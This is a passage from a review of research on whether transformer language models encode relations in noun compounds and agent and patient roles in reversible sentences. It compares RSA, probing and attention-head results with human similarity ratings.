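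The choice of features also limits the results. An MLEM divides importance only among the listed features, so if a missing feature varies together with a listed one, its effect is attributed to the listed one. The 12 features include the gender, number and frequency of the noun in each position, which partly identify the noun, but none directly records whether two sentences have the same participant in the same role. A study of roles could add features for the same agent and the same patient, along with one for shared nouns regardless of role. It would need both active and passive sentences, or the agent feature would be indistinguishable from a feature for the first noun.

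## Relations inside two-noun phrases

Compounds are convenient for studying meaning beyond shared words because little else varies. "Mountain cabin" and "mountain magazine" have the same grammar and length, and differ only in the second noun and in the relation a reader infers between the nouns.

### A negative result from 2020

Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, started with 3,345 pairs of short phrases that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1 ("average person" and "ordinary citizen" scored 0.72). At each layer of BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, XLNet and XLM-RoBERTa, they correlated these ratings with the cosine similarities of the phrases' vectors. The similarities matched the ratings well, especially when each vector was the average of the hidden states of the phrase's tokens.

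They then kept only the 410 pairs in which one phrase reverses the other. People gave "adult female" and "female adult" a similarity rating of 0.81, while "law school" and "school law" got 0.38. Both phrases in each pair contain the same words, so word overlap can't explain why people rate some pairs as more similar than others. Correlations dropped sharply, often to about zero. Placing the phrases in full sentences helped, but the highest correlation was still below 0.3.

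To check whether cosine similarity was missing something, Yu and Ettinger also trained a small neural network to decide from two phrases' vectors whether the phrases were paraphrases. Accuracy was high on ordinary pairs but fell to slightly above chance (0.5) when every pair shared exactly half its words. With sentence context, it reached only about 0.6. They concluded that the vectors relied heavily on word content, with "little evidence of nuanced composition", where composition means combining the meanings of words into the meaning of a phrase.

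The models did well on one classic test of composition, in which "horse ran" should be closer to "gallop" than to "dissolve", and "color ran" closer to "dissolve" than to "gallop". But "horse" is related to "gallop" on its own, and Yu and Ettinger suspected that such associations explained the result.

The reversed pairs are a severe test because restricting the data to them removes not only differences in word overlap but also the useful contrast between related and unrelated words, as in "average person" and "ordinary citizen". The low correlations are good evidence that the earlier success came mostly from the words themselves, but weaker evidence that the models contain no information about how the words relate.

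### Five compounds at a time

Ormerod and colleagues tested relations more directly and reached a more positive conclusion. They used 300 compounds from a psychology experiment by Gagné (2001), each labelled with one of 16 thematic relations. The compounds form 60 groups of five, each containing a target, such as "mountain breeze", and four other compounds. Two of the four share the target's second noun and two share its first. In each pair, one compound has the same relation as the target and the other doesn't.

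Five compounds make ten pairs, of which the analysis used nine:

| Pair | Shared noun | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| "mountain breeze" / "kitchen breeze" | "breeze" | same |
| "mountain breeze" / "mountain cabin" | "mountain" | same |
| "kitchen breeze" / "mountain cabin" | none | same |
| "mountain breeze" / "storm breeze" | "breeze" | different |
| "kitchen breeze" / "storm breeze" | "breeze" | different |
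| "mountain breeze" / "mountain magazine" | "mountain" | different |
| "mountain cabin" / "mountain magazine" | "mountain" | different |
| "kitchen breeze" / "mountain magazine" | none | different |
| "storm breeze" / "mountain cabin" | none | different |

Two of the three pairs with the same relation share a noun, as do four of the six pairs with different relations. Because the proportion is the same in both sets, the word RDM and the relation RDM have a correlation of exactly zero. In each set, a third of the pairs share the first noun and a third share the second, so a model whose distances depended only on which nouns two compounds share would score 0 with the relation RDM, even if it gave one position more weight than the other.

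The tenth pair is "storm breeze" and "mountain magazine". Ormerod and colleagues left it out because the design compares these two compounds only with the target. In some groups, the two corresponding compounds might share a relation.

This balance rules out shared nouns as the source of a positive correlation, but nouns with related meanings could still produce one. Mountains and kitchens are places, while a storm is an event, so a model that recorded only the meanings of individual words could put "mountain breeze" closer to "kitchen breeze" than to "storm breeze". The relation RDM predicts the same ordering.

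### Results by layer

Ormerod and colleagues put each compound in a minimal sentence, such as "They are war riots". They tested six types of model:

- BERT, in 25 versions trained from different random starting points
- RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but a different training recipe
- DistilRoBERTa, a six-layer model trained to imitate RoBERTa
- XLNet, also trained on English but with a different objective
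- XLM, a multilingual model
- a BERT trained on Japanese

The last two were controls. They could respond to repeated English words without representing much about English compounds.

The four English models had positive correlations with the relation RDM at every layer. RoBERTa's were the highest, peaking at around 0.2. The English models' correlations were generally highest in early or middle layers, and BERT's declined over its last few layers. XLM's correlation started low and rose almost steadily, with its highest values in the final three layers.

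The Japanese model had the lowest correlations overall, as expected, but the correlations for its individual nouns were still consistently above zero. Ormerod and colleagues suggest that the model learned some English from Japanese Wikipedia. Chance could also explain the result, since every layer processed the same 60 groups and a coincidence in those groups could affect all the layers.

### Nouns together and in separate sentences

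To separate the relation from the meanings of the individual nouns, Ormerod and colleagues ran each compound in two ways. For example, the model processed "They are war riots" in the "together" condition, and "It is a war" and "They are riots" in the "separate" condition. In both conditions, they averaged the hidden states for "war" and "riots". Anything that the model associates with either noun alone is available in both conditions, but attention heads can move information between the nouns only in the "together" condition.

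RoBERTa matched the relation RDM significantly better in the together condition at nine of its 12 layers, DistilRoBERTa at five of six, and BERT at seven of 12. XLNet, XLM and the Japanese model showed no significant gain at any layer. Ormerod and colleagues later write that "almost all layers" of the English models benefited, but this overstates the result, since the gain was significant at 21 of those models' 42 layers.

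A gain in the together condition shows that context matters, but it doesn't necessarily show that the vectors encode the relation. "War" modifies another noun in "war riots" and stands alone in "It is a war", so its hidden state could differ for grammatical reasons. A neighbouring noun can also clarify a word's sense. "Mountain" indicates that "cabin" means a small house and not part of an aircraft, and that alone could bring "mountain cabin" closer to other compounds about places. A stricter control would take "war" from one compound and "riots" from another, so that each noun had a partner, but the wrong one.

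### Eighteen relations instead of one

Several relations can fit the same compound, so a single label describes it crudely. For 60 of the compounds, Ormerod and colleagues used earlier data in which 34 people had judged how well each of 18 relations applied, which gives each compound a list of 18 numbers. "Gas lamp" and "propane stove" have similar lists because the first noun in each names the fuel, while "rain drops" has a very different list.

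The researchers built two hypothesis RDMs from these ratings. One recorded only whether two compounds had the same top-rated relation, and the other compared all 18 ratings. The models generally matched the simpler RDM better. In RoBERTa, the second noun's hidden states best matched the top-relation RDM, and the first noun's best matched the RDM based on all 18 ratings.

With the full ratings, processing the nouns together usually gave a higher correlation than processing them separately, but the gain was significant at only three layers of RoBERTa and one of DistilRoBERTa. When those two models processed the nouns separately, their correlations never exceeded 0.02. BERT's correlations were nearly as high with the nouns processed separately as with them processed together.

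These 60 compounds also lack the balance of the groups of five. Some share a noun, such as "construction equipment" and "steel equipment", and Ormerod and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may have slightly raised the Japanese model's score.

Their last experiment used a probe. For each pair of compounds *i* and *j*, they trained a linear regression on the other 58 to predict the 18 ratings from the pooled vector. They then predicted the ratings of the two held-out compounds, $\tilde{Y}_i$ and $\tilde{Y}_j$, and counted a success if these fitted the true ratings better the right way round than swapped:

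$$d(\tilde{Y}_i, Y_i) + d(\tilde{Y}_j, Y_j) < d(\tilde{Y}_i, Y_j) + d(\tilde{Y}_j, Y_i)$$

Here *d* is the mean squared error. Guessing would succeed on half of the 1,770 pairs. The table gives the number of layers in each experiment at which the together condition was significantly better.

| Model | Layers | RSA, one label | RSA, 18 ratings | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (25 versions) | 12 | 7 | 0 | 11 |
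| RoBERTa | 12 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| XLNet | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| XLM | 12 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Japanese BERT | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The probe results look much stronger than the RSA results, but the significance test was probably too lenient. It randomly swapped the two conditions' outcomes for each pair separately, which treats the pairs as independent even though every compound appears in 59 of them. Swapping the conditions for whole compounds would have accounted for this overlap. The gain at three layers of the Japanese model is another reason for caution.

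Shared words can lead to errors in the probe's predictions. For "construction equipment", most models' predictions favoured "made of" and "derived from", the relations in "steel equipment". With only 58 training examples, the regression seems to have learned to predict that equipment is made of whatever the first noun names.

### Why XLNet looks like word association

XLNet's correlation with the relation labels was about the same whether it processed the nouns together or separately. In the separate condition, the correlation was highest at the first layer, where the hidden states are still close to the embeddings. When Ormerod and colleagues looked at each noun on its own, XLNet's best match came from the second noun's hidden states in the first few layers.

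A model that built up the relation by combining the nouns should instead match weakly when the nouns are apart, and better as the layers exchange information between them. RoBERTa comes closer to this pattern. XLNet seems to rely on associations between single words and relations, such as between "magazine" and "about". These associations can produce a positive correlation even when word overlap is perfectly balanced.

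The probe results complicate this account because XLNet gained from the together condition at all 12 layers. Even allowing for the test's leniency, XLNet's hidden states may contain some information about the combination that has little effect on the distances between compounds. The probe and the first RSA experiment also used different compounds and different descriptions of the relations, which may explain part of the disagreement.

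Relying on word associations may be a reasonable way to interpret compounds. According to the psychological theory behind Gagné's materials, people are guided by the relation that the first noun most often has in other compounds. But because the relation can often be inferred from the nouns alone, compounds are a limited test of whether a model can represent who or what stands in which relation. The reversible sentences that Denning and colleagues used for agents and patients remove that clue.

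### How much is a correlation of 0.2?

Ormerod and colleagues call their peak correlation of about 0.2 "moderately positive". Yu and Ettinger's best controlled correlations were also below 0.3, but they interpreted these as a sign that the models largely missed phrase meaning. The materials differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but part of the disagreement is about how to describe small correlations.

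The average correlation of 0.2 is unlikely to be due to chance. In a single group, a correlation over nine unrelated distances would typically differ from zero by about 0.35, or somewhat more because the distances share compounds. Averaging over 60 groups reduces this chance variation to roughly 0.05.

The size of the correlation also depends on how strongly shared nouns affect the distances. Suppose a shared noun reduces the distance by *w*, a shared relation reduces it by *s*, and nothing else matters. Because the two RDMs are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the correlation with relations is

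$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + w^2}}$$

If a shared noun matters five times as much as a shared relation, *r* is 0.196. Balancing the overlap keeps shared nouns from creating a correlation with relations, but shared nouns still add variation that lowers the correlation. Partial correlation would remove that variation. Real distances also vary for other reasons, which lowers *r* further, so a correlation of 0.2 would mean that relations matter more than a fifth as much as shared nouns. Such a correlation is compatible with both lexical dominance and a real effect of relations.

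The labels are another limit because people disagree about them. *Compound Interpretation Is Based on Analogy* (Shen and Baayen, 2026) cites a study of 600 English compounds in which people chose among 16 relations. Participants agreed unanimously on only two compounds, and the median compound received more than five different relations. No model could match single labels perfectly if compounds don't have a single relation. But disagreement can't be the main reason for the low correlations, because the 18 ratings record it in detail and the models matched them less well than they matched the top relation alone.

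### Newer models

Most later work on composition compares a compound's vector with the vectors of its parts, rather than sorting compounds by relation. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) did this for 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore", using embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Adding the vectors for "book" and "store" gave a good approximation to the vector for "bookstore". Across the compounds, the average cosine similarity was 0.85 for the Google and Mistral models and 0.61 for OpenAI's. A regression that transformed each part's vector before adding them reached 0.92 for Google, 0.91 for Mistral and 0.77 for OpenAI.

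BERT also had a high cosine similarity, 0.89 for simple addition, but unrelated compounds were nearly as similar to each other. BERT scored 0.29 and the newer models about 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how much the real matches differed from random pairs. Nagar and colleagues conclude that the newer models are highly compositional.

Yu and Ettinger would probably describe the same result as reliance on word content. A sum ignores word order, so it predicts the same vector for "law school" and "school law". The regression can treat the first and second words differently, but "mountain" still contributes the same amount whether "cabin" or "magazine" follows. Neither method can represent a relation that depends on the particular pair of nouns. The better these methods fit the phrase vectors, the less such a relation can affect similarity. But a cosine of 0.85 still leaves about 28% of the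 vector's squared length unexplained, and that part could encode relations.

The comparison with BERT is also uneven. Nagar and colleagues took BERT's vector from the special marker at the start of the input, while the other models were built to produce vectors for whole texts. They found that invented compounds such as "zoodough" fit the sum as well as real ones, and inferred that compositionality comes from the models' architecture rather than their training. But the models had still learned about "zoo" and "dough" from their training data, so an untrained model would have been a better test.

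Shen and Baayen predict a compound's vector by analogy. They add the vectors of its parts and the average shifts seen in other compounds containing each part. This method was more accurate than a similar regression on most of 44,731 Mandarin compounds, using embeddings that don't change with context. It again has no term for the particular combination, so word-level associations can predict much of a compound's meaning.

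Language models do less well with idioms. An "eager beaver" is a hardworking person, so its vector should be closer to that of "hardworking person" than to that of "impatient rodent", which replaces each word with a synonym. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) makes such comparisons for 280 English and 180 Portuguese compounds, using models up to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and an OpenAI embedding model. It concludes that the models don't yet represent idiomatic meaning accurately and that their use of context doesn't go far beyond superficial clues from the words.

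*Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a closer parallel to the together and separate conditions. It compared the vector for a whole word with the sum of the vectors for its parts. In Aya and Gemma 2, the sum resembled the whole-word vector even when the model had processed the parts separately. In Llama and Llama 3.1, it did so only when the parts had appeared in the same context. Models therefore still seem to differ in how much they depend on context to combine parts, as XLNet and RoBERTa did.

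The depth at which a model combines parts also depends on whether they form a word or a sentence. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) disabled individual components while a model assembled a word from its tokens. Disabling the feed-forward network at layer 1 lowered the model's score for successful assembly from 0.95 to 0.78, while disabling those beyond layer 3 had almost no effect. For whole sentences, *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a sum of concept vectors, such as those for "location" and "genre", reproduced a sentence's vector. In a BERT-style sentence model, the fit improved in deeper layers before declining at the top.

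## Sentences with agent and patient exchanged

Denning and colleagues ran two experiments on reversible sentences, in which the nouns give no clue to the roles. In the first, they compared how much similarity falls when a sentence's roles, grammar or words change. In the second, they looked for role information that a similarity score over all hidden units could miss.

Denning and colleagues published a conference paper on BERT and GPT-2 in 2024. A longer preprint in 2025 added the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Persimmon, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The results below come from the preprint unless stated otherwise. All four models were trained only to predict next or missing words and had no later training to follow instructions or satisfy human raters.

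### Four variants of each sentence

The first experiment has 94 base sentences, each with four variants:

| Variant of "the lawyer saved the author" | What changes |
|---|---|
| "the author saved the lawyer" | roles |
| "the author was saved by the lawyer" | grammar |
| "the attorney rescued the writer" | content words |
| "the attorney was rescued by the writer" | content words, grammar and roles |

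Denning and colleagues found the near-synonyms with GloVe, an older set of word vectors in which words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. They took each sentence's vector from the full stop (or BERT's opening marker) and standardised every unit over a large sample of American English before computing cosine similarities.

In all four models, the variants fell in the same order, from most to least similar to the base sentence:

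1. the role-reversed sentence
2. the passive with the same roles
3. the near-synonyms with the same roles
4. the sentence in which everything changes

The differences were statistically significant in every model. Denning and colleagues report them for the last layer and say the main findings held across layers. They also estimated how often a new set of sentences would show each difference. The table gives their 95% confidence intervals.

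| More similar to the base | Less similar | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 | Persimmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roles changed | grammar changed | 95–100% | 88–98% | 77–91% | 87–97% |
| grammar changed | words changed | 71–87% | 95–100% | 57–76% | 53–73% |
| roles changed | words changed | 97–100% | 100% | 76–90% | 85–97% |
| words changed | everything changed | 66–84% | 61–79% | 60–79% | 65–83% |

The order is least reliable between the passive and the near-synonyms in the two larger models, where a quarter to nearly half of new sets might show the opposite order.

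For comparison, 120 people rated the similarity of sentence pairs from 24 of the 94 sets on a scale from 1 to 100. Each person saw one pair of each kind, each from a different set, mixed with five unrelated pairs to make the study's purpose less obvious. They rated the near-synonym and passive sentences about equally similar to the base sentence. They rated the role-reversed sentence much lower, at a level statistically indistinguishable from the sentence in which everything changes. Human ratings therefore followed roles, with no detectable effect of words or grammar beyond that of roles.

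### Grammar over roles, and words over roles

Denning and colleagues emphasise the comparison between the role-reversed sentence and the passive. Both contain "lawyer", "saved" and "author", mention the author first and end in "lawyer", so neither noun order nor the final word favours one of them. The role-reversed sentence was still closer to the base, and they conclude that grammar influences the vectors more than roles do. Because all three sentences share the same content words, this comparison is no evidence that content words outweigh roles.

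That evidence comes from the near-synonym sentences. "The attorney rescued the writer" keeps the grammar and roles of the base sentence, yet it was less similar to the base than the role-reversed sentence was. Denning and colleagues write that this "perhaps reflects lexical overlap", which is plausible, but they don't test it further. Poor synonyms could also have lowered the similarity, but they can't have changed the meaning much, because human raters judged these sentences as close to the base as the passives were.

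Word overlap may explain the finding about grammar too, because the passive adds "was" and "by". The earlier calculation from embeddings alone, extended to the fourth variant, gives these similarities to the base sentence:

| Variant | Cosine from words alone |
|---|---|
| roles changed | 1.00 |
| grammar changed | 0.88 |
| words changed | 0.57 |
| everything changed | 0.50 |

This is the order found in all four models, so the first experiment can't show whether the passive is further from the base because it is a different construction or because it contains two more words. The main results use the representation at the full stop, but mean pooling gave qualitatively the same results.

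It also cannot show that roles have no effect. That would require the fairer test described earlier, which compares two passives that differ only in who saved whom. The second experiment has many such pairs.

### Twelve ways to describe a gift

The sentences in the second experiment describe one person giving something to another. Denning and colleagues call the receiver the patient, although many linguists would say "recipient". The sentences differ in three grammatical features:

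- active or passive ("the man gave…" or "…was given by the man")
- the form of the objects ("gave the woman the milk" or "gave the milk to the woman")
- simple or cleft, where a cleft moves one participant to the front for emphasis ("it was the milk that the man gave the woman")

Clefts can emphasise different participants, so there are 12 structures in total. Each structure appears once with the man as the giver and once with the woman, so a set has 24 sentences. There are 50 sets, each with different words, for a total of 1,200 sentences.

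Every structure appears with each person in turn as the giver, so words and grammar can be held equal. A difference in similarity can then come only from the roles or from the order in which the sentences mention the two people.

Denning and colleagues tested whether same-role pairs were more similar than opposite-role pairs, and how this varied with how many of the three features differed. They describe this analysis as exploratory. The last four columns of the table show which kind of pair was more similar. The noun-order column is a count from their list of structures.

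| Features that differ | Same-role pairs that mention the two people in the same order | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 | Persimmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 of 28 structure pairs | no difference | same roles | same roles | same roles |
| 2 | 9 of 25 | no difference | opposite roles | no difference | no difference |
| 3 | 1 of 8 | no difference | opposite roles | no difference | no difference |

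The top row is consistent with three models representing roles, but noun order would produce the same result. Same-role pairs usually mention the man and the woman in the same order when one feature differs, whereas opposite-role pairs usually do when two or three differ. A model that encoded noun order but not roles would therefore favour same-role pairs in the top row and opposite-role pairs in the other two, as GPT-2 does. Llama 2 and Persimmon show no difference in the lower rows. Information about roles may be offsetting noun order there, or larger differences in grammar may be hiding both effects.

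BERT's result also changed between versions. In the 2024 version, Denning and colleagues reported a small but significant advantage for same-role pairs that differed in one feature, but in the 2025 version the advantage is no longer significant.

Pairs that differed in none of the three features are harder to interpret. In every model, opposite-role pairs were more similar than same-role pairs, but only opposite-role pairs can match exactly in structure. If the analysis included every pair, as the description suggests, 12 of the 22 opposite-role pairs in each set had identical structures and none of the 10 same-role pairs did. Grammar alone could therefore explain the result, even if roles do affect similarity.

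People again rated same-role pairs as more similar, whether the sentences differed in one, two or three features. The three-feature ratings are especially informative because the same-role sentences in that test mentioned the two people in opposite orders.

### Testing a classifier on unseen structures

Role information in a few units would hardly change a cosine similarity. Denning and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier, which could weight each unit separately. It used the difference between two sentences' vectors to predict whether the sentences had the same or opposite roles.

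They trained on 10 of the 12 structures and tested on pairs formed from the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible choices of the two. Each round had 9,000 training pairs and 200 test pairs. They left out pairs with identical structures, which would be easy to classify because they always have opposite roles.

The held-out structures are meant to block shortcuts. With only active and passive sentences, a classifier could follow the rule that roles match if the nouns are in opposite orders and just one sentence contains "by". This rule fails for "the man gave the milk to the woman" and "it was the woman who the man gave the milk to", which have the same roles, opposite noun orders and no "by". A classifier might learn this exception if it saw the structure in training, but it can't if the structure appears only in the test.

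The design doesn't block shortcuts completely. In 11 of the 12 structures, all but that cleft, the giver is the person after "by" or, if there is no "by", the person mentioned first. Someone who followed this rule would be right about 55 of the 66 pairs of structures, or 83%. High average accuracy therefore wouldn't rule out this shortcut, so it matters whether accuracy is even across structures. The test held out structures, but the same 50 sets of people and objects appear in training and testing, so success wouldn't show that a classifier could handle new participants.

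The classifiers did poorly. Many scored significantly above chance (0.5), but mostly below 0.6. The best result was for layer 5 of GPT-2, with a confidence interval from 0.594 to 0.667. Its accuracy ranged from 0.995 on one pair of held-out structures to 0.32 on another, and it was at or below chance on nearly 35% of the pairs. Denning and colleagues suspect overfitting. The score of 0.32, well below chance, suggests that the classifier had learned a cue that pointed the wrong way in those structures. The larger models did no better than GPT-2. Layer 1 of Llama 2 also passed 0.6, with similarly uneven results.

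### An attention head that follows the agent

Role information was clearer in BERT's attention heads. For each of the 144 heads, Denning and colleagues took the weights between the two people, the verb and the object given, except those between the verb and the object, which left 10 numbers per sentence. They then ran the same classification test on pairs of sentences. They limited the analysis to BERT, the only bidirectional model of the four.

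Several heads did well. The best, head 5 in layer 11, had an accuracy of 0.79. Its accuracy fell only from 0.801 when no grammatical features differed to 0.784 when all three did. A head following the "by" rule would succeed on most pairs of structures but fail on every pair that included the exceptional cleft. This head's results on individual pairs don't show that split, and the confidence interval for its average accuracy was narrow, from 0.784 to 0.801.

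In this head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient, and so did the transferred object. Patients also attended more to agents than agents did to patients. These patterns held in most of the structures, wherever the agent appeared in the sentence.

Denning and colleagues compare the head's 0.79 with a human figure of 0.703, the share of participants who gave higher similarity ratings to same-role pairs when the sentences differed in one or two features. This share is only a rough proxy for accuracy, because it counts people rather than sentence pairs and because participants were judging overall similarity, not who gave what to whom. It also depends on the sentences. In the 2024 version, where the pairs differed in two or three features, Denning and colleagues reported 56.9%, with another 11.7% rating both kinds of pair equally. The comparison shows that the head carries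 a good deal of information about roles, but not that BERT identifies agents better than people do.

### Objections and replies

Denning and colleagues took their vectors from a single token, and they accept that other tokens could hold information about roles. They also tried mean pooling and, in BERT, the verb's hidden state, but neither made a qualitative difference. In the left-to-right models, only the final token was a real option.

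They also acknowledge that they used only cosine similarity and linear classifiers. They defend the classifiers by citing earlier studies in which linear methods detected sentiment, truthfulness, places and dates in hidden states. If hidden states contained information about roles that linear methods could not detect, the models would have to store roles differently from all of these properties.

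This reply leaves out a difficulty with the task. Suppose one unit is +1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. A linear classifier can identify the giver from this unit perfectly. Subtracting the values for two sentences gives 0 when the roles match, and +2 or −2 when they don't, depending on which sentence comes first. A linear classifier has one cut-off, so it can separate 0 from +2 or from −2, but not from both, and would get at most three of the four combinations of givers right. Always subtracting in the same direction, for instance with the man-as-giver sentence first, would solve the problem. The score of 0.995 shows that this limit didn't apply to all the tests. Even so, deciding whether two sentences have the same roles is harder for a linear classifier than naming the agent of one sentence, so poor accuracy on the first task doesn't rule out success on the second.

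The models are also open to criticism because they date from 2018 to 2023 and none has more than 8 billion parameters. Denning and colleagues deliberately chose models without instruction training because they wanted to know what word prediction alone can teach, and they regard human feedback as information from outside language. They saw no sign that the larger models represented roles better, but four models from different families are too few to establish a trend with size. They also acknowledge that other architectures, training texts or human feedback could change the result.

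Finally, the researchers asked people to rate similarity but measured the models' hidden states. The rating task invites people to think about meaning, whereas a model computes its hidden state at a full stop to predict what comes next. Denning and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and note that brain recordings, which are a closer comparison, do contain information about roles. They decided against prompting the models because a model could fail by misunderstanding the word "agent" or succeed through a shallow heuristic. Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin (2025) did use prompts in *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis*, but avoided some of the jargon problem by breaking the roles down into properties, such as whether a participant acted deliberately or changed state.

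### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have repeated the first experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, but several later studies address related questions. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) found clear information about who did what in the representation of the full stop, where Denning and colleagues had found little. Zhang and McCoy used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. Linear probes on the final layer of Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy.

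This takes more than a record of which words were present. But every sentence was active, so the subject was always the first noun and named the one doing the seeing. The probes could have relied on grammar or word order without any information about roles. They also had to identify only one noun in one construction, while the classifiers of Denning and colleagues had to compare two sentences across constructions they hadn't been trained on. The newer models may represent participants better, but the easier task could explain much of the difference.

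Zhang and McCoy also propose a formula for how the vectors combine words with positions. Each word has a vector *f* and each position in the sentence has a vector *r*. (They call the positions "roles", but these are grammatical functions such as subject and object.) The model combines each word with its position by multiplying every number in *f* by every number in *r*, written $f \otimes r$, and adds the results:

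$$x = f_{\text{lawyer}} \otimes r_{\text{subj}} + f_{\text{saved}} \otimes r_{\text{verb}} + f_{\text{author}} \otimes r_{\text{obj}}$$

After a fitted linear transformation, this formula accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the full stop's hidden states in the three language models and more than 90% in three embedding models.

The formula shows how probes can identify the subject easily even when role reversal hardly changes similarity. Suppose all the vectors have length 1, different words are at right angles, and the subject and object vectors have a cosine of *c*. Leaving out the linear transformation, the similarity between a sentence and its role-reversed version is

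$$\cos(x, x_{\text{reversed}}) = \frac{1 + 2c}{3}$$

If *c* is 0.9, this is 0.93. A probe can still recover the subject, because the position vectors only need to be linearly independent, however small the angle between them. A paraphrase might instead replace all three words with near-synonyms in the same positions. If each synonym has a cosine of 0.5 with the original word and is at right angles to the others, the similarity is 0.5. The role-reversed sentence is therefore closer than the paraphrase whenever *c* is above 0.25. So the order that Denning and colleagues found is compatible with vectors that record which noun was the subject.

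Zhang and McCoy used passives to test which word the models predict next. The input was "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the expected next word was "linguist". They then ran the same text with "actor" in place of "linguist" and replaced one hidden state at a time with the matching state from the first run. Replacing the subject's state in early layers, or the final token's state in late layers, moved the prediction towards "linguist". Replacements calculated from their formula gave almost identical results, with correlations above 0.999. This shows that the information in these states affects the output. But a model could predict "linguist" without understanding the passive, because the linguist is the only person the second sentence hasn't already mentioned.

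In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) used questions to study roles. They trained small models with 0.4 to 57 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on Wikipedia text. They then froze the layers and trained a linear output to find the part of a sentence that answers a question such as "Who took a walk?" They scored the overlap between the predicted and correct answers from 0 to 100.

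| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Random layers, never trained | 24.2 | 26.1 |
| Trained layers, frozen | 36.4 | 44.7 |
| All layers trained on the questions | 44.6 | 65.8 |

Word prediction therefore taught the models something useful for finding participants, but training on the questions added more, especially in the largest model. The frozen models could still adjust their word embeddings. Griffiths and Musolesi prevented this by training probes at each layer of the original models, and the scores fell to between 10 and 26, although the probes used only 500 examples. The sentences also came from ordinary text, so the scores don't show how the models would do on reversible events.

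Studies that include the passive have reached different conclusions. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026) tests models with puzzles made from sequences of sentences. It concludes that the models had learned the difference between active and passive, including the subject's change from agent to patient. In these puzzles, the subject's role changes with the verb form, so a representation of the verb form alone could explain the result.

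*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) tested both groups on a made-up verb, "blorked", whose meaning was hard or impossible to guess from the nouns around it. People did about equally well on active and passive test sentences. The language models were reliably less accurate on the passives, and the study concludes that they largely failed to transfer what they had learned from one construction to the other, or did so imperfectly. Some people guessed a meaning for the verb, but they didn't generalise reliably better than the rest, so people could connect the two constructions without knowing what the event was. A model that has trouble with this may still handle the passives of familiar verbs such as "save", because its training text contains many examples of both forms.

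## Comparison with human ratings and brain recordings

In the worked example, roles had one eighth as much effect on distance as words did. We need a standard from outside the model to judge whether that is too little, because a sentence's vector also has to record topic, tense, style and much else.

Researchers have compared models against two human standards: how similar people judge sentences to be, and how similar people's brain activity is when they read them. Denning and colleagues used the first, and their participants rated sentences as more similar when the roles matched, even when one sentence was active and the other passive. James Fodor and his co-authors have made larger comparisons using both standards. Their results depend heavily on which sentence pairs they include, and the two standards don't agree well.

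### Pairs where shared words mislead

Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2025), in *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, collected ratings for 2,800 pairs of handwritten sentences, a dataset they call STS3k. About 20 people rated each pair from 1 to 7. In 1,065 ordinary pairs, similar meanings mostly go with shared words. The other 1,735 pairs, which they call adversarial, break that link in both directions:

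- **Added modifiers:** "The plane crashed in the desert" and "The cargo plane crashed in the rocky desert near the oasis at night" share the same core event, but the second sentence has many extra words.
- **Swaps:** "The professor asked the student for help" and "The student asked the professor for help" have the same words but different meanings.

There are also smaller groups of paraphrases and of sentences that describe opposite situations.

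If we count only content words, the earlier formula for word overlap gives the professor pair a similarity of 1 and the plane pair $3/\sqrt{3 \times 7}$, or 0.65. People instead rated pairs with added modifiers as more similar than swapped pairs, and they rated swapped pairs as less similar when more elements changed places. The similarities from a model that records only words should therefore correlate negatively with people's ratings of the adversarial pairs.

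The table shows Spearman correlations with the human ratings. SentBERT, OpenAI's embedding model and DefSent are transformers that produce sentence vectors. DefSent had extra training on matching words with their dictionary definitions.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 0.800 | −0.291 |
| SentBERT | 0.866 | 0.145 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.890 | 0.184 |
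| DefSent | 0.868 | 0.494 |
| Hybrid | 0.652 | 0.647 |

The hybrid is the researchers' own model. A program labels the parts of each sentence with eight categories, such as verb, agent, patient and location, and the model averages the word vectors within each one. The similarity of sentences *A* and *B* is then a weighted combination:

$$\text{sim}(A, B) = \sum_{r} \beta_r \, \cos(A_r, B_r)$$

where $A_r$ is the vector for role *r* in sentence *A*, and the weight $\beta_r$ is 3 for the verb, 2 for the agent, patient and theme, and 0.5 for the rest. For the professor pair, the model compares "professor" with "student" as agents, so the similarity falls even though the words are the same.

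The researchers corrected the program's labels by hand and based the hybrid's larger weights on human ratings of other, simpler sentences, help that the transformers did not get. But learning the weights from STS3k itself made little difference, so the choice of weights is unlikely to explain the gap.

As in the worked example, the baseline isn't zero. A model that uses only the words scores −0.291, so SentBERT's score of 0.145 shows that its vectors reflect more than word content, though they still match human judgement poorly.

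Swaps don't always change only the roles. In one pair, "The firm paid for the project with the new government" becomes "The new government projected increased pay for the firm". "Project" is now a verb and the event has changed, so low ratings for such pairs reflect more than a change of participants.

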